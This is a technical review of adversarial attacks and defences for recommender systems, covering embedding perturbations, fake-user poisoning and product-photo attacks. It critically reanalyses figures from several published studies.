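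### Is PGD fifteen times stronger?

Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues describe PGD's impact after 25 steps as 15.1 times that of FGSM. They get this figure by dividing the accuracy that remains after FGSM (0.1216) by the accuracy that remains after PGD (0.0080). FGSM lowers accuracy by 0.0817 and PGD by 0.1953, so PGD does about 2.4 times as much damage.

The reported advantage of PGD is a ratio of the nDCG left after each attack, so it grows without limit as the nDCG left after PGD approaches zero. Between 25 and 50 steps, PGD lowers nDCG by only another 0.0029, but the reported advantage rises from 15.1 times to 23.8 times.

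The same method gives a much smaller figure for the APR model. After 50 steps, PGD leaves an accuracy of 0.1106, while FGSM leaves 0.2147, which the study reports as 1.94 times the impact. But PGD reduces accuracy by 0.1315 and FGSM by only 0.0274, a ratio of 4.8. By this measure, switching to a multi-step attack makes more difference against the defended model than against the undefended one, as one would expect from a defence designed around single-step attacks.

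The study also claims that after 25 steps the BPR model performs about as badly as a random recommender and has lost everything it learned about individual users. The attacked model is useless to a customer, but its lists are still some way from random. Its nDCG@10 is 0.0080, nearly sixty times the roughly 0.00014 expected from picking ten of the 33,164 items at random, although the two values look alike on a chart whose axis runs to 0.25.

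Before the attack, the top-ten lists on LastFM included 6,220 different items in total. After 25 BIM steps they included 10,928, but with more steps the number fell as low as 1,948. Random lists for the same number of users would include about 19,000. A long attack therefore ends with the model recommending a small set of unsuitable items to everybody.

Merra split the items that the model still recommends correctly after 150 steps into four groups by popularity. On MovieLens, BIM reduced the BPR model's nDCG for the most popular group from 0.300 to 0.167. The other three groups started between 0.035 and 0.054 and fell to 0.005 or less. These group scores do not average to the overall scores, so only the falls within a group are informative. The APR model followed the same pattern under BIM, with nDCG falling to 0.198 for the most popular group and to zero for the rest.

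This affects how to read the study's conclusion that the defended model keeps half of what it learned about users' personal preferences. On MovieLens, most of what it keeps may be a tendency to recommend popular films, which takes little knowledge of any one user.

### Did the attacks have the same budget?

All three attacks have ε = 0.5, but they apply it differently. The single-step attack rescales its perturbation to a Euclidean length of 0.5. BIM and PGD take steps of length 0.125 and limit only how far each number in the vector may move, to 0.5. If 25 steps all went in the same direction, they would cover 3.125, or 6.25 times the length of the single step. The limit would not necessarily prevent this, because a 64-number vector can move a distance of 4 if every number moves by 0.5.

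Actual steps change direction, so the distance would be shorter than 3.125. But if the experiments followed the published formulas, the multi-step attacks had the advantages of recomputing the gradient and being able to travel further. The study does not separate the effects of the two. He and colleagues' results for longer single steps showed that distance alone can do a great deal of damage.

The image version of PGD avoids this problem. In Merra's definition, both the step and the clip limit the change to each pixel, so extra steps cannot take the attack outside the region that a single step of size ε can reach.

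The mismatch also weakens the study's finding that multi-step attacks do equal damage with a smaller ε. With 25 steps on LastFM, BIM and PGD matched the single-step attack at ε = 0.5 using an ε of only about 0.1, for both the BPR and the APR model. Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues conclude that multi-step attacks need a fifth of the perturbation budget. But at ε = 0.1 each step has length 0.025, so 25 steps can cover up to 0.625, slightly more than the single step's 0.5. The attacks may have done equal damage because they moved the embeddings about equally far.

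A fairer comparison would project every perturbation back to a Euclidean length of ε. A simpler check would start BIM from zero and stop it after four steps of ε/4, so that it could move no further than the single-step attack. The eleven-user example suggests that repeated steps would still help the attack under an equal budget, but the published averages cannot show by how much.

### Denser data, less damage

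A dataset's density is the share of possible user-item pairs it records. It is about 4.5 per cent for MovieLens 1M and 1 per cent for this LastFM sample. Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues made ten smaller versions of each dataset by removing users and items with fewer than $k$ interactions, with $k$ between 10 and 100. A higher $k$ leaves a denser dataset.

PGD did less damage to the BPR model on the denser versions. On MovieLens, nDCG fell by 43.79 per cent at a density of 5.07 per cent and by 28.90 per cent at 13.87 per cent. A line fitted to the MovieLens results has a slope of −96.10, or about one percentage point less damage for each extra percentage point of density. For the APR model the slope is only −3.65, so density made little difference.

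The team's explanation is that denser data make the model more robust by tying users and items more closely together. However, removing rare users and items also shrinks the dataset and changes the ratio of users to items, and the study found that damage rises with dataset size and with that ratio. Because the filter changes density, size and ratio at once, the experiment cannot show which one protects the model. A smaller catalogue alone could produce the same pattern, because an item that falls behind a given share of its competitors drops fewer places when there are fewer competitors.

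### What later work has tested

The 2020 experiments cover two datasets and one type of model. Merra notes that the attack can run against any recommender trained with BPR, but he too tested only matrix factorisation. In the conference version, *MSAP* (2021), Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues analysed how the attacks change fairness measures. The thesis shows why such measures need careful interpretation under attack. On LastFM, the BPR model served men better than women, with an nDCG of 0.218 against 0.143. BIM almost eliminated this gap by making the recommendations bad for everyone, reducing nDCG to 0.007 for men and 0.009 for women.

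Training APR on multi-step perturbations is the obvious next defence, but neither the 2020 study nor the thesis tried it. The thesis leaves defences against these attacks to future work. One obstacle is the computation needed to run a multi-step attack at every training update.

Several later papers still used single-step methods. *Towards More Robust and Accurate Sequential Recommendation with Cascade-guided Adversarial Training* (2023) describes FGSM as the most common way to find the perturbation in adversarial training. *Stability of Explainable Recommendation* (2024) uses random noise and the norm-scaled step from He and colleagues to test recommenders that explain their suggestions.

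*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Embedding Learning in Federated Recommendation* (2026) uses the same single step in recommenders that train without pooling users' data. The step approximates the worst nearby point as part of a search for flat regions of the loss, which is intended to improve recommendations on new data. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) applies the worst-case idea to fake-user attacks, where the attacker has to choose discrete interactions and cannot simply follow a gradient.

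Other researchers have changed the size of the perturbation. *Robust Recommender System* (2023), a survey, singles out two methods, VAT and PamaCF, for varying the perturbation instead of keeping it uniform. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) introduced PamaCF in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*. It gives users with longer embeddings larger perturbations during training. They proved that, in a simplified system with a single item, one more pass of adversarial training leaves a lower error than one more pass of ordinary training. The proof requires the perturbation to stay below a limit that depends on the length of the user's embedding.

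That theorem has little bearing on multi-step attacks on BPR, because Zhang and colleagues use a loss that is linear in the score, so every user keeps the same weight however far the attack has gone. The weights therefore cannot shift as they did in the earlier example, where the shift let four steps reverse all eleven pairs. Their experiments test the defence against fake users, who change the embeddings only through the training data.

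## Does changing a model's parameters correspond to a real attack?

Changing a model's parameters usually does not correspond to a real attack. The embeddings are stored on the operator's servers, and anyone who could rewrite them would already control the recommender. A lantern seller with that access would not need a gradient, because she could raise the lantern's score for every customer directly or edit the finished lists. Perturbing the embeddings makes more sense as a way to train a model, or to test how sensitive a trained model is to small changes in its parameters.

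### What the test measures

Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues acknowledge in the introduction to their 2020 study of multi-step attacks that their perturbations do not represent an intruder who enters the system and changes its parameters. They ask whether training can leave a model in a state where a small change ruins its recommendations. They suggest that such a change might come when new users or products arrive and the operator updates the model. But in the same introduction they also describe perturbations as a way to steer recommendations towards illegitimate ends, such as reducing trust in a competitor's platform, so readers can easily mistake the results for security findings.

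An ordinary update differs from the attack in its direction. It moves the embeddings so as to lower the loss on the new data, while the attack moves them so as to raise the loss as fast as possible. The attack therefore gives a pessimistic estimate. If a model stayed accurate under the worst change of a given length, it would stay accurate under any other change of that length, including an update. (Gradient attacks only approximate the worst change, so a good result is not a guarantee.)

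The length of a change is also a poor measure of what full retraining does. Suppose the shop retrains from a new random start and the two coordinates of every embedding come out swapped. Ana's vector moves from (1.0, 0.2) to (0.2, 1.0), a distance of 1.13, which is more than twice the common budget of 0.5. The stove's vector moves from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9). Ana's score for the stove is still 0.92, and nobody's recommendations have changed.

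The test is still useful for checking stability. If two models are equally accurate and their embedding vectors are of similar length, an operator has some reason to prefer the one that loses less accuracy when its embeddings change.

The perturbation would be evidence about security only if an attacker could cause it, and no known action by a user or seller does. The attack moves every user's and every item's vector at once, in coordinated directions. A fake account only adds purchases to the training data, and training then determines how the embeddings change.

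Changing a model's parameters comes closest to a real attack in federated recommenders, where users' devices compute updates to the model and send them to a central server. A malicious participant can submit a false update to an item's embedding. *Robust Recommender System* classifies manipulating gradients as poisoning, alongside manipulating data. However, the attacker cannot choose the change to the whole model, because the server combines the false update with everyone else's.

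### Why the training helps accuracy

Chen and colleagues attribute APR's gains in accuracy to its tendency to find flat regions of the loss. They derive this tendency by linking APR to sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method designed to find such regions.

They began by testing whether APR needs both of its terms, the clean BPR loss and the perturbed one. On four datasets, they raised the weight α on the perturbed loss from 0.01 to 1,000. Accuracy mostly improved until α reached about 100 and then levelled off. Training on the perturbed loss alone did slightly better than using both terms on every dataset except Yelp. They therefore dropped the clean term and rewrote what was left:

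$$\min_{\Theta}\ L(\Theta) + R(\Theta), \qquad R(\Theta) = \max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} L(\Theta+\Delta) - L(\Theta)$$

Here $R$ is the sharpness, which is how much the loss can rise within a distance ε of the current embeddings. Suppose two sets of embeddings both have a training loss of 0.10, but the worst loss within that distance is 0.12 for the first set and 0.60 for the second. The two sets are equally good under the plain BPR objective, but the first is better under the adversarial training objective.

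The straight-line forecast behind the single-step attack gives a simple estimate of the sharpness:

$$R(\Theta) \approx \varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla L(\Theta)\rVert_2$$

A steep slope means a sharp position. At an exact minimum the slope is zero, so the estimate would miss any sharpness that comes from curvature. In practice, training uses small batches of triples, and the slope for one batch is rarely zero.

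Chen and colleagues also adapt a bound from the research on sharpness-aware minimisation. It limits the expected loss on new data, $L_{\mathcal D}$, in terms of the loss on the training set, $L_{\mathcal S}$:

$$L_{\mathcal D}(\Theta) \le \max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon} L_{\mathcal S}(\Theta+\Delta) + h\!\left(\lVert\Theta\rVert_2^2/\varepsilon^2\right)$$

The function $h$ increases with embedding length. He and colleagues found that APR makes embeddings longer. The second term can therefore grow while the first shrinks, so the bound alone does not show that APR generalises better. The measured gains are better evidence. On a dataset of Amazon book reviews, APR raised recall@10, the share of a user's held-out items that appear in the top ten, from 0.0207 to 0.0241.

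The bound also assumes that the training data and the new data come from the same source. A seller who adds a thousand fake accounts breaks that assumption, because the shop then trains on both real and fake customers but serves only real ones. A flat region of the loss on the poisoned data could be one where the model reliably recommends her lantern.

### What the gain in accuracy costs

In their 2021 study of APR, Anelli and colleagues measured what else changes when matrix factorisation switches from BPR to APR. They used an Amazon dataset with 3,915 users and 2,549 items, and MovieLens 100K, a film dataset with 943 users and 1,682 items. They hid one interaction per user and examined lists of 50 recommendations.

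| Measure | Amazon, BPR | Amazon, APR | MovieLens, BPR | MovieLens, APR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nDCG@50 | 0.0656 | 0.0687 | 0.1222 | 0.1260 |
| Recall@50 | 0.2077 | 0.2130 | 0.3871 | 0.3966 |
| Share of catalogue recommended to anyone (%) | 99.37 | 90.58 | 71.22 | 71.22 |
| Average popularity of recommended items | 106.59 | 131.30 | 176.64 | 177.33 |
| Less popular items per list of 50 | 17.7 | 14.1 | 14.4 | 14.2 |

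("Less popular" means outside the top fifth of the catalogue by popularity.)

On Amazon, nDCG rose by 4.63 per cent. Recall also rose, with about 21 more users having their hidden item in the top 50. Catalogue coverage fell by 8.85 per cent, so about 224 products no longer appeared in any user's list, and the average popularity of recommended items rose by 23.18 per cent. Anelli and colleagues mark the changes in nDCG, coverage and popularity as statistically significant, but not the change in recall.

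On MovieLens, nDCG rose by 3.15 per cent with almost no side effects. Coverage did not change, and average popularity rose by 0.39 per cent. Anelli and colleagues suggest that sparse data may make the side effects worse, since Amazon is the sparser dataset, but two datasets are too few to test that. The researchers also tuned ε and α over wide ranges, so the two APR models may have trained with quite different amounts of noise.

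A shop could reasonably accept this trade, but the sellers of those 224 products would lose out without any attack having taken place.

### Does parameter noise protect against fake users?

He and colleagues kept APR separate from research on fake profiles, but later papers connected the two. *Robust Recommender System* describes APR's perturbations as a way to "simulate the effects of malicious attacks". Zhang and colleagues, who proposed PamaCF, reason that fake users do their harm by changing the embeddings, so a model trained to tolerate changed embeddings should also tolerate fake users.

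The argument has a gap because APR protects the rankings in its training data, and after a poisoning attack that data includes the fake users' purchases. If a fake user "bought" the lantern, APR trains the model to rank the lantern highly for that user even when the embeddings change. The extra training could therefore strengthen the attack.

#### The theory

In Zhang and colleagues' single-item system, each user either likes ($r=1$) or dislikes ($r=-1$) the item. The user embeddings start as random draws around $r\bar u$, where $\bar u$ is a fixed average vector. The item's embedding $v$ starts as the average of the user embeddings, each multiplied by that user's rating. The system predicts "like" when the dot product of the user and item embeddings is positive. The attacker poisons the system by directly inserting fake user embeddings, with a limit on the absolute value of each entry.

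Their theorem about the benefit of one more adversarial pass also holds on this poisoned data. The reason becomes clearer from the update to a single user's embedding. With learning rate η and adversarial weight α, the loss and the single-step perturbation give:

$$u_{\text{new}} = \left(1 - \frac{\eta\alpha\varepsilon}{\lVert u\rVert}\right)u + \eta\,(1+\alpha)\,r\,v$$

An ordinary pass would give $u + \eta\, r\, v$. The adversarial pass takes a step $1+\alpha$ times as long in the right direction and shrinks the old vector, so the step has a larger relative effect. The longer step does not depend on the noise. As ε approaches zero, the shrinkage disappears, but with α = 1 the step is still twice as long. A higher learning rate would do much the same in this system, so the theorem gives little evidence about whether the perturbation itself protects anyone.

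The theorem also concerns the system's errors about what genuine users like, which Zhang and colleagues argue any attack must increase. But a seller cares about how many people see her lantern, and their own experiments show that these errors and an item's exposure can move in opposite directions.

#### The measurements

Zhang and colleagues trained recommenders on data containing fake users and counted how many genuine users then saw the target items. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran the same tests for VAT in *Improving the Shortest Plank*. They set the attack budget at 1 per cent, about 300 accounts on the Gowalla check-in data, and promoted five items that had not been in any user's top 50 before the attack. That budget is ten times the maximum that Mao and colleagues considered realistic.

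The four attacks fill the fake profiles differently. The random attack combines the target with random items, the bandwagon attack combines it with popular items, and DP and Rev choose the items by optimisation. For matrix factorisation, the table gives the percentage of genuine users with a target item in their top 50, averaged over the targets. Lower percentages are better for the defender.

| Dataset | Training | Random | Bandwagon | DP | Rev |
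|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | No defence | 0.148 | 0.120 | 0.201 | 0.246 |
| Gowalla | APR | 0.201 | 0.184 | 0.034 | 0.261 |
| Gowalla | SharpCF | 0.204 | 0.169 | 0.303 | 0.350 |
| Gowalla | VAT | 0.121 | 0.101 | 0.028 | 0.103 |
| Gowalla | PamaCF | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.021 | 0.079 |
| Yelp | No defence | 0.035 | 0.073 | 0.223 | 0.153 |
| Yelp | APR | 0.012 | 0.057 | 0.185 | 0.098 |
| Yelp | SharpCF | 0.034 | 0.072 | 0.226 | 0.152 |
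| Yelp | VAT | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.142 | 0.090 |
| Yelp | PamaCF | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.135 | 0.045 |

The percentages are small. With no defence, the random attack on Gowalla shows each target to about 44 of the 29,858 users.

APR's record is mixed. On Yelp, fewer users saw the targets under all four attacks. On Gowalla, APR cut the success of the DP attack by more than 80 per cent, but more users saw the targets under the other three attacks. Those three increases may be chance, because the results varied a good deal between runs: the random attack scored 0.148 ± 0.030 without a defence and 0.201 ± 0.091 with APR. One increase on MIND, a news dataset, is harder to dismiss. There the random attack's success rose from 0.032 ± 0.007 to 0.083 ± 0.013. Across the three datasets, APR reduced the attack's success in seven of the eleven tests and increased it in four. (The Rev attack ran out of memory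 on MIND.)

Measuring accuracy does not reveal this. Under the bandwagon attack on Gowalla, APR raised recall@20 from 11.24 to 12.90 per cent, but the share of users who saw one of the attacker's target items also rose, from 0.120 to 0.184 per cent.

SharpCF's results are the clearest evidence against treating flatness as a defence. Chen and colleagues designed SharpCF to reach the same flat regions as APR, and the two methods have almost the same recall@20 on clean Gowalla data (13.20 and 13.06 per cent). Under the DP attack on Gowalla, SharpCF raised the attacker's success from 0.201 to 0.303 per cent, while APR lowered it to 0.034 per cent. On Yelp, SharpCF made almost no difference. APR's protection against DP on Gowalla therefore probably doesn't come from flatness or accuracy alone.

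APR did better with LightGCN, a recommender that builds each embedding partly from those of neighbouring users and items. APR reduced the attacks' success in ten of eleven tests and left the other unchanged to three decimal places. Some of the reductions, such as the fall from 0.718 to 0.655 per cent under the Rev attack on Gowalla, were small compared with the variation between runs. So the benefit seems to depend on the recommender as well as the attack and the data.

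Both papers describe adversarial training as a stable defence across attacks. The results in these tables support that for VAT and PamaCF, which reduced attack success in every test, but not for APR or SharpCF on Gowalla. On average, attack success under PamaCF was roughly half that under the best competing method.

VAT varies the perturbation between users based on an experiment by Zhang, Sun and colleagues. They trained models on poisoned data for 300 passes and checked every 30 passes which users had a target item in their top 50 recommendations. Most users never had one, and almost none had one at all ten checks. Users with a low training loss were affected more often. A model that fits a user's history closely is more likely to learn the false link between that history and the target item.

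VAT is therefore meant to give low-loss users larger perturbations, but the published formula gives them smaller ones. A user whose loss is half the average gets 12 per cent of the maximum perturbation, while a user whose loss is one and a half times the average gets 88 per cent. If this is a misprint, the results are unaffected. If the experiments used the formula as published, VAT works for some reason other than the one its designers give.

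The popularity bias that Anelli and colleagues found is another possible explanation for some of the successes. The main tests promote extremely unpopular items, and a method that favours popular items will tend to keep these out of the recommendation lists whether or not it resists manipulation. Zhang, Sun and colleagues also tested attacks that promote popular items on Gowalla, and VAT still beat the other defences. This makes popularity bias a less likely explanation for VAT's success, but it does not settle the question for APR.

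The two papers should count as one body of evidence because the same team wrote both, and the matrix factorisation results for APR and for the undefended model are identical. Some of the accuracy figures also look odd. On Gowalla, the undefended model's nDCG@20 is 7.16 per cent on clean data and 8.17 per cent under the DP attack. Fake users are unlikely to have improved the rankings that much, so the runs may have differed in some other way too. Replication by another group would be very useful.

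### Are the attacks that matter all at training time?

*Robust Recommender System* covers only attacks on training. It argues that some recommenders, including collaborative filters, can't make recommendations for new users or items until someone updates the model, so they offer little opportunity to study changed inputs at the time of use. It therefore defines a recommender as robust if its test performance changes by no more than a set amount when the training data change within a budget, and this definition doesn't include embedding perturbations.

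The argument holds for plain matrix factorisation, whose only inputs are IDs. A new customer has no embedding, and the seller's fake purchases have no effect until the shop trains its model on them. This is a good reason to weigh fake users more heavily than perturbed embeddings when judging security.

The argument fails for sequential recommenders, which read a customer's recent actions in order and predict the next one. Such a model can serve a new customer after a few clicks, without any change to its parameters. If malware on Ana's phone adds a kettle and a toaster to her session, her next recommendations may change at once. Some collaborative filters can do this too, including the neural recommender Mult-VAE, which takes a user's whole purchase history as its input.

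The survey itself includes work on changed inputs. One method trains sequential recommenders on perturbed interaction sequences. Another is for factorisation machines, which score a list of yes-or-no features and the interactions between them. It guarantees a limit on how far the score can move if an attacker flips at most $p$ features. For example, if the score is 0.8 and flipping two features can lower it by at most 0.5, the score will stay positive under any attack of that size. The guarantee applies to a trained model.

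Changing an input still requires access to it. The survey describes attacks on existing users' interactions as relatively rare, because attackers can seldom edit other people's histories. The lantern seller would need control of Ana's account or device to alter Ana's session, and the change would affect only Ana. Fake accounts are easier to obtain and can affect many customers. However, the seller controls her own product page, and some recommenders use its photograph or description to compute scores.

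## What can an attacker do by changing an item's image or text?

A seller can try to raise her product's rank by retouching its photo or rewording its title, if the recommender uses them. *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues, 2021) points out that a shop with millions of products can hardly photograph them all itself. Amazon therefore lets sellers upload product photos, and YouTube lets creators upload thumbnails.

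Photographs suit evasion attacks because a trained recommender can score a new photograph without retraining, and because an attacker can alter it in small steps. Each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible change is 1.

### From a pixel to a place in the list

Most of these studies attack VBPR (visual Bayesian personalised ranking), a matrix factorisation model with an extra term for the item's image. VBPR turns an image into a rank in four stages.

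1. An image extractor reads the pixels and outputs a list of numbers, the features. The extractor is usually a public image classifier without its final layer. One common choice, ResNet-50, outputs 2,048 features.
2. A learned matrix $E$ converts the features into a vector as short as an embedding.
3. The recommender combines this vector with the user's and item's embeddings to compute a score.
4. It sorts the items by score.

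Tang, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System*, use a slightly simplified version, in which $c_i$ is the feature vector of item $i$:

$$\hat y_{ui} = p_u^{\top}\left(q_i + E\,c_i\right)$$

Suppose the lantern seller lists a new lantern that nobody has bought. Its embedding $q_i$ has learned nothing yet, so take it as zero and let the photograph determine the whole score. The extractor outputs three features, (2, 1, 0), and the matrix is

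$$E=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.1&0.3\\0.1&0&0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

The product $E\,c_i$ is (0.5, 0.2). Ana's embedding is (1.0, 0.2), so her score for the lantern is 0.54, and a rival torch with a score of 0.60 ranks above it. Her score for the lantern rises by 0.22 per unit of the first feature, 0.10 per unit of the second and 0.34 per unit of the third. If the seller can retouch the photograph to raise the third feature from 0 to 0.3, the score becomes 0.642 and the lantern overtakes the torch.

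To find the right retouching, the attacker follows the same path backwards with the chain rule, where $x$ is the pixel values:

$$\frac{\partial \hat y_{ui}}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial \hat y_{ui}}{\partial c_i}\cdot\frac{\partial c_i}{\partial x}$$

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 colour values. If changing one value by one level moves the score by a millionth, changing every value by one level in the direction that raises the score adds about 0.15.

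Tang and colleagues demonstrated the effect on pictures from Pinterest. VBPR originally ranked a picture that a user had saved above three that the user had not saved. A single-step perturbation (FGSM) with ε = 0.007 reversed the order. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, this changes each value by less than two of the 255 levels. However, the demonstration perturbed all four pictures, and a seller can alter only their own.

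### Perturbing the features or the photograph

Tang and colleagues saw two possible causes. The extractor may turn a small change in pixels into a large change in features, or the recommender may turn a small change in features into a large change in score. Their defence, AMR (adversarial multimedia recommendation), deals only with the second. It applies the idea of APR to the features instead of the embeddings:

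$$\hat y'_{ui} = p_u^{\top}\left(q_i + E\,(c_i + \Delta_i)\right)$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the perturbation, chosen to raise the BPR loss as in APR. Tang and colleagues considered perturbing the pixels instead, but that would have required training the extractor together with the recommender, and purchase data are too sparse to train a network with so many parameters. Computing each perturbation would also have required backpropagating through the whole extractor. AMR keeps the extractor fixed, so it can improve $E$ but not the features themselves.

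An attacker would have trouble changing $c_i$ directly, as with embeddings, because the features are stored on the shop's servers. A given change to $c_i$ may also be impossible to produce with a photograph. Cohen and colleagues note that every pixel affects every feature, so finding pictures that each change only one feature is intractable. AMR may therefore train against some perturbations that no picture could cause.

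In TAaMR (Di Noia, Malitesta and Merra, 2020), the attacker uses FGSM or the multi-step attack PGD to alter a product's photograph so that the image classifier assigns the product to a different category. The attacker needs the classifier's weights, which are often public, but doesn't need write access to the shop's stored features.

In *Adversarial Item Promotion*, Liu and Larson (2021) study attacks that target the ranking instead of the category. They define three attackers, who differ in what they know.

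- **The insider** has the trained user embeddings. Liu and Larson call this scenario "not particularly realistic" and use it as an upper bound on the damage.
- **The expert** has the extractor and a picture of one product that sells well, the hook item. Anyone can find a hook item by watching sales or advertisements.
- **The semantic attacker** has a hook item but no access to the extractor.

The hook item helps because visual recommenders treat products with similar features alike. The simplest recommender in the study, AlexRank, scores a product by how close its features are to those of the user's past purchases. Moving the lantern's features towards those of a best-selling headlamp will tend to raise the lantern's score for everyone who bought the headlamp.

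Liu and Larson insert a new product into a short list of candidates that an ordinary BPR model has already chosen for the user, and a visual recommender then ranks the list. They chose new products because recommenders rely on pictures most when there are no purchases to learn from. They also point out that a shop could protect established products simply by refusing to let sellers change a photograph once people have started buying. Neither AMR nor standard defences such as image compression removed the danger in their tests. (Another option is to clean the photograph before extracting its features, which *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2023) combines with detection of altered images.)

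### Does a sturdier extractor protect the rankings?

If the extractor is the weak point, adversarial training of the extractor ought to help. *An Empirical Study of DNNs Robustification Inefficacy in Protecting Visual Recommenders* (Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues, 2020) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with two adversarially trained versions, one of which used free adversarial training, a procedure that needs less computation. Both were trained on images perturbed by up to 4 levels per colour value.

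The experiments tested three recommenders (VBPR, AMR and a factorisation machine) on Amazon datasets of men's clothing (7,371 products) and women's clothing (2,981), and on data from Tradesy, a second-hand marketplace (1,670). In each dataset, the attacker perturbed the photographs of a category that the recommenders rarely showed so that the classifier would mistake them for a category shown about four times as often. The attacker aimed to have sandals classified as running shoes, T-shirts as brassieres, and suits as trench coats.

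Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows everything about the extractor, sees the recommendation lists, and can replace photographs on the shop's servers. After the attack, they trained a new recommender on the altered photographs. Their results therefore show the effect of poisoning as well as evasion, and may not apply to a shop that doesn't retrain.

FGSM and PGD were each tested with limits of 4 and 8 levels of change per colour value, and PGD took ten steps. Because both attacks had the same limits on every value, this is a fairer test of repeated steps than the 2020 study of embeddings. The table shows the average number of products from the attacked category in a user's top 20 with the 8-level limit.

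| Dataset | Recommender | Extractor | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Men | VBPR | Ordinary | 0.64 | 0.61 | 1.57 |
| Amazon Men | VBPR | Adversarially trained | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Amazon Men | AMR | Ordinary | 0.39 | 0.31 | 2.13 |
| Amazon Men | AMR | Adversarially trained | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Amazon Women | VBPR | Ordinary | 0.44 | 0.41 | 1.45 |
| Amazon Women | VBPR | Adversarially trained | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
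| Tradesy | VBPR | Ordinary | 0.41 | 0.73 | 1.70 |
| Tradesy | VBPR | Adversarially trained | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Tradesy | AMR | Ordinary | 0.37 | 0.59 | 1.60 |
| Tradesy | AMR | Adversarially trained | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

(The published formula divides by the length of the list, but many of the reported values exceed 1 and they grow roughly in proportion to list length, so they are almost certainly counts.)

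With the ordinary extractor, PGD multiplied the category's exposure by 2.5 to 5.5. FGSM raised it on Tradesy but not on the Amazon data. AMR gave no protection against PGD and had the largest increase in the table.

Training the extractor helped more than the study's title suggests. After PGD, the attacked category appeared 56 to 80 per cent less often with the trained extractor than with the ordinary one. Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues still conclude that the defence fails, because attacks usually still increased the category's exposure with the trained extractor. For VBPR on Amazon Men, exposure rose from 0.30 to 0.62, but that is no higher than the 0.64 that sandals got from the ordinary extractor without any attack.

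The pre-attack results for the trained extractor may also be unreliable. Before the attack, AMR with this extractor recommended only 224 different products on Amazon Men. After PGD it recommended 1,496, close to the 1,586 it recommended with the ordinary extractor and no attack. Slightly altering photographs in one category would be unlikely to cause such a jump. The run without an attack may have differed in some other way, in which case part of the apparent damage would come from the baseline.

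The attacks affected the factorisation machine least, barely changing its recommendations, but this is not useful evidence of robustness. On Amazon Men, the model placed only 0.27 per cent of hidden purchases in the top 20, which is what 20 products picked at random from 7,371 would achieve. Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues explain that the software they used was not designed to handle so many image features.

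An attack's success rate against the classifier is a poor guide to the damage it does to the ranking, because the recommender receives the image's features but not its category label. On Amazon Men, the Carlini–Wagner attack made the ordinary classifier assign the wrong category 89 per cent of the time, yet sandals appeared slightly less often in VBPR's lists. PGD succeeded 100 per cent of the time and more than doubled the sandals' exposure. The two attacks differed much more in how far they moved the features, with PGD's mean squared change between six and seven times as large. These results support Liu and Larson's decision to attack the ranking directly.

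### Attacking a recommender that the seller cannot inspect

A seller usually doesn't know the shop's matrix $E$ or its embeddings. Cohen and colleagues designed an attack that works without them. They assume that the shop uses a public extractor, that the seller can open an account and see where her product ranks for that account, and that the shop rescores the product each time she uploads a new photograph.

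1. Open an account with the same purchase history as the person to be reached.
2. Make 32 slightly different random versions of the photograph. Upload each one and record the product's score or rank for that account. Compute the features of each version with a private copy of the extractor.
3. Estimate from these 32 results how the score depends on each feature.
4. Use the extractor's own gradients to work out how the score depends on each pixel, and move every colour value by at most one level in the direction that raises the score.
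5. Repeat from step 2, up to 20 times.

In step 3, infinitely many sets of 2,048 slopes fit the 32 results exactly, so the attack uses the set with the smallest Euclidean length. Suppose there are two features and one trial, in which the features change by (0.3, 0.4) and the score rises by 0.05. The slopes (0.06, 0.08) fit, since 0.3 × 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.05, and no shorter pair does. More trials are not always better. With 2,048 trials the solution is unique, but it fitted the particular trial pictures so closely that the attack failed.

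If the shop shows only ranks, the attacker replaces the score with $1 - r/N$, where $r$ is the product's rank and $N$ the number of products. These values have the wrong scale, but that doesn't matter because step 4 uses only the sign of each slope.

Cohen and colleagues tested the attack on Amazon clothing (455,412 products) and electronics (224,852 products). They attacked VBPR and DeepStyle, a similar model that also uses product categories. For each test, they drew 100 random user-product pairs. The table shows how many of the 100 products ended up in their paired user's top 20. Almost none would have been there before the attack.

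| Dataset | Recommender | Full knowledge | Scores visible | All ranks visible | Top 1% of ranks visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | VBPR | 91 | 58 | 53 | 23 |
| Clothing | DeepStyle | 83 | 52 | 54 | 10 |
| Electronics | VBPR | 60 | 27 | 27 | 50 |
| Electronics | DeepStyle | 66 | 29 | 29 | 20 |

Seeing ranks instead of scores made little difference. Even for electronics, where pictures add only 2 per cent to VBPR's accuracy, more than a quarter of the products reached the top 20. The figure of 50 for VBPR on electronics is odd, because the attacker did better with 1 per cent of the ranking than with all of it. Cohen and colleagues don't explain this, but when the product is too far down the list to be visible, the attack first takes extra steps on a helper account, which may have contributed.

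Copying a best-seller's photograph moved products up by thousands of places on average, but almost never into anyone's top 20. The catalogue had 455,412 products, so a gain of several thousand places was easily too small to matter. In Liu and Larson's attacks, the new product faces less competition because it starts on the short list.

The attack is hard to carry out in practice because it needs 640 uploads to reach one person, with 32 versions in each of 20 rounds. A smaller variant, with 16 versions in each of 15 rounds, needs 240 uploads and succeeded about half the time on clothing when all ranks were visible. If a shop refreshed its rankings once a day, 640 uploads would take 21 months. Liu and Larson's rule against changing the photographs of established products would stop the attack on those products. VBPR also has no embedding for a new account until the shop trains one, so the attacker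 would have to wait for an update before starting.

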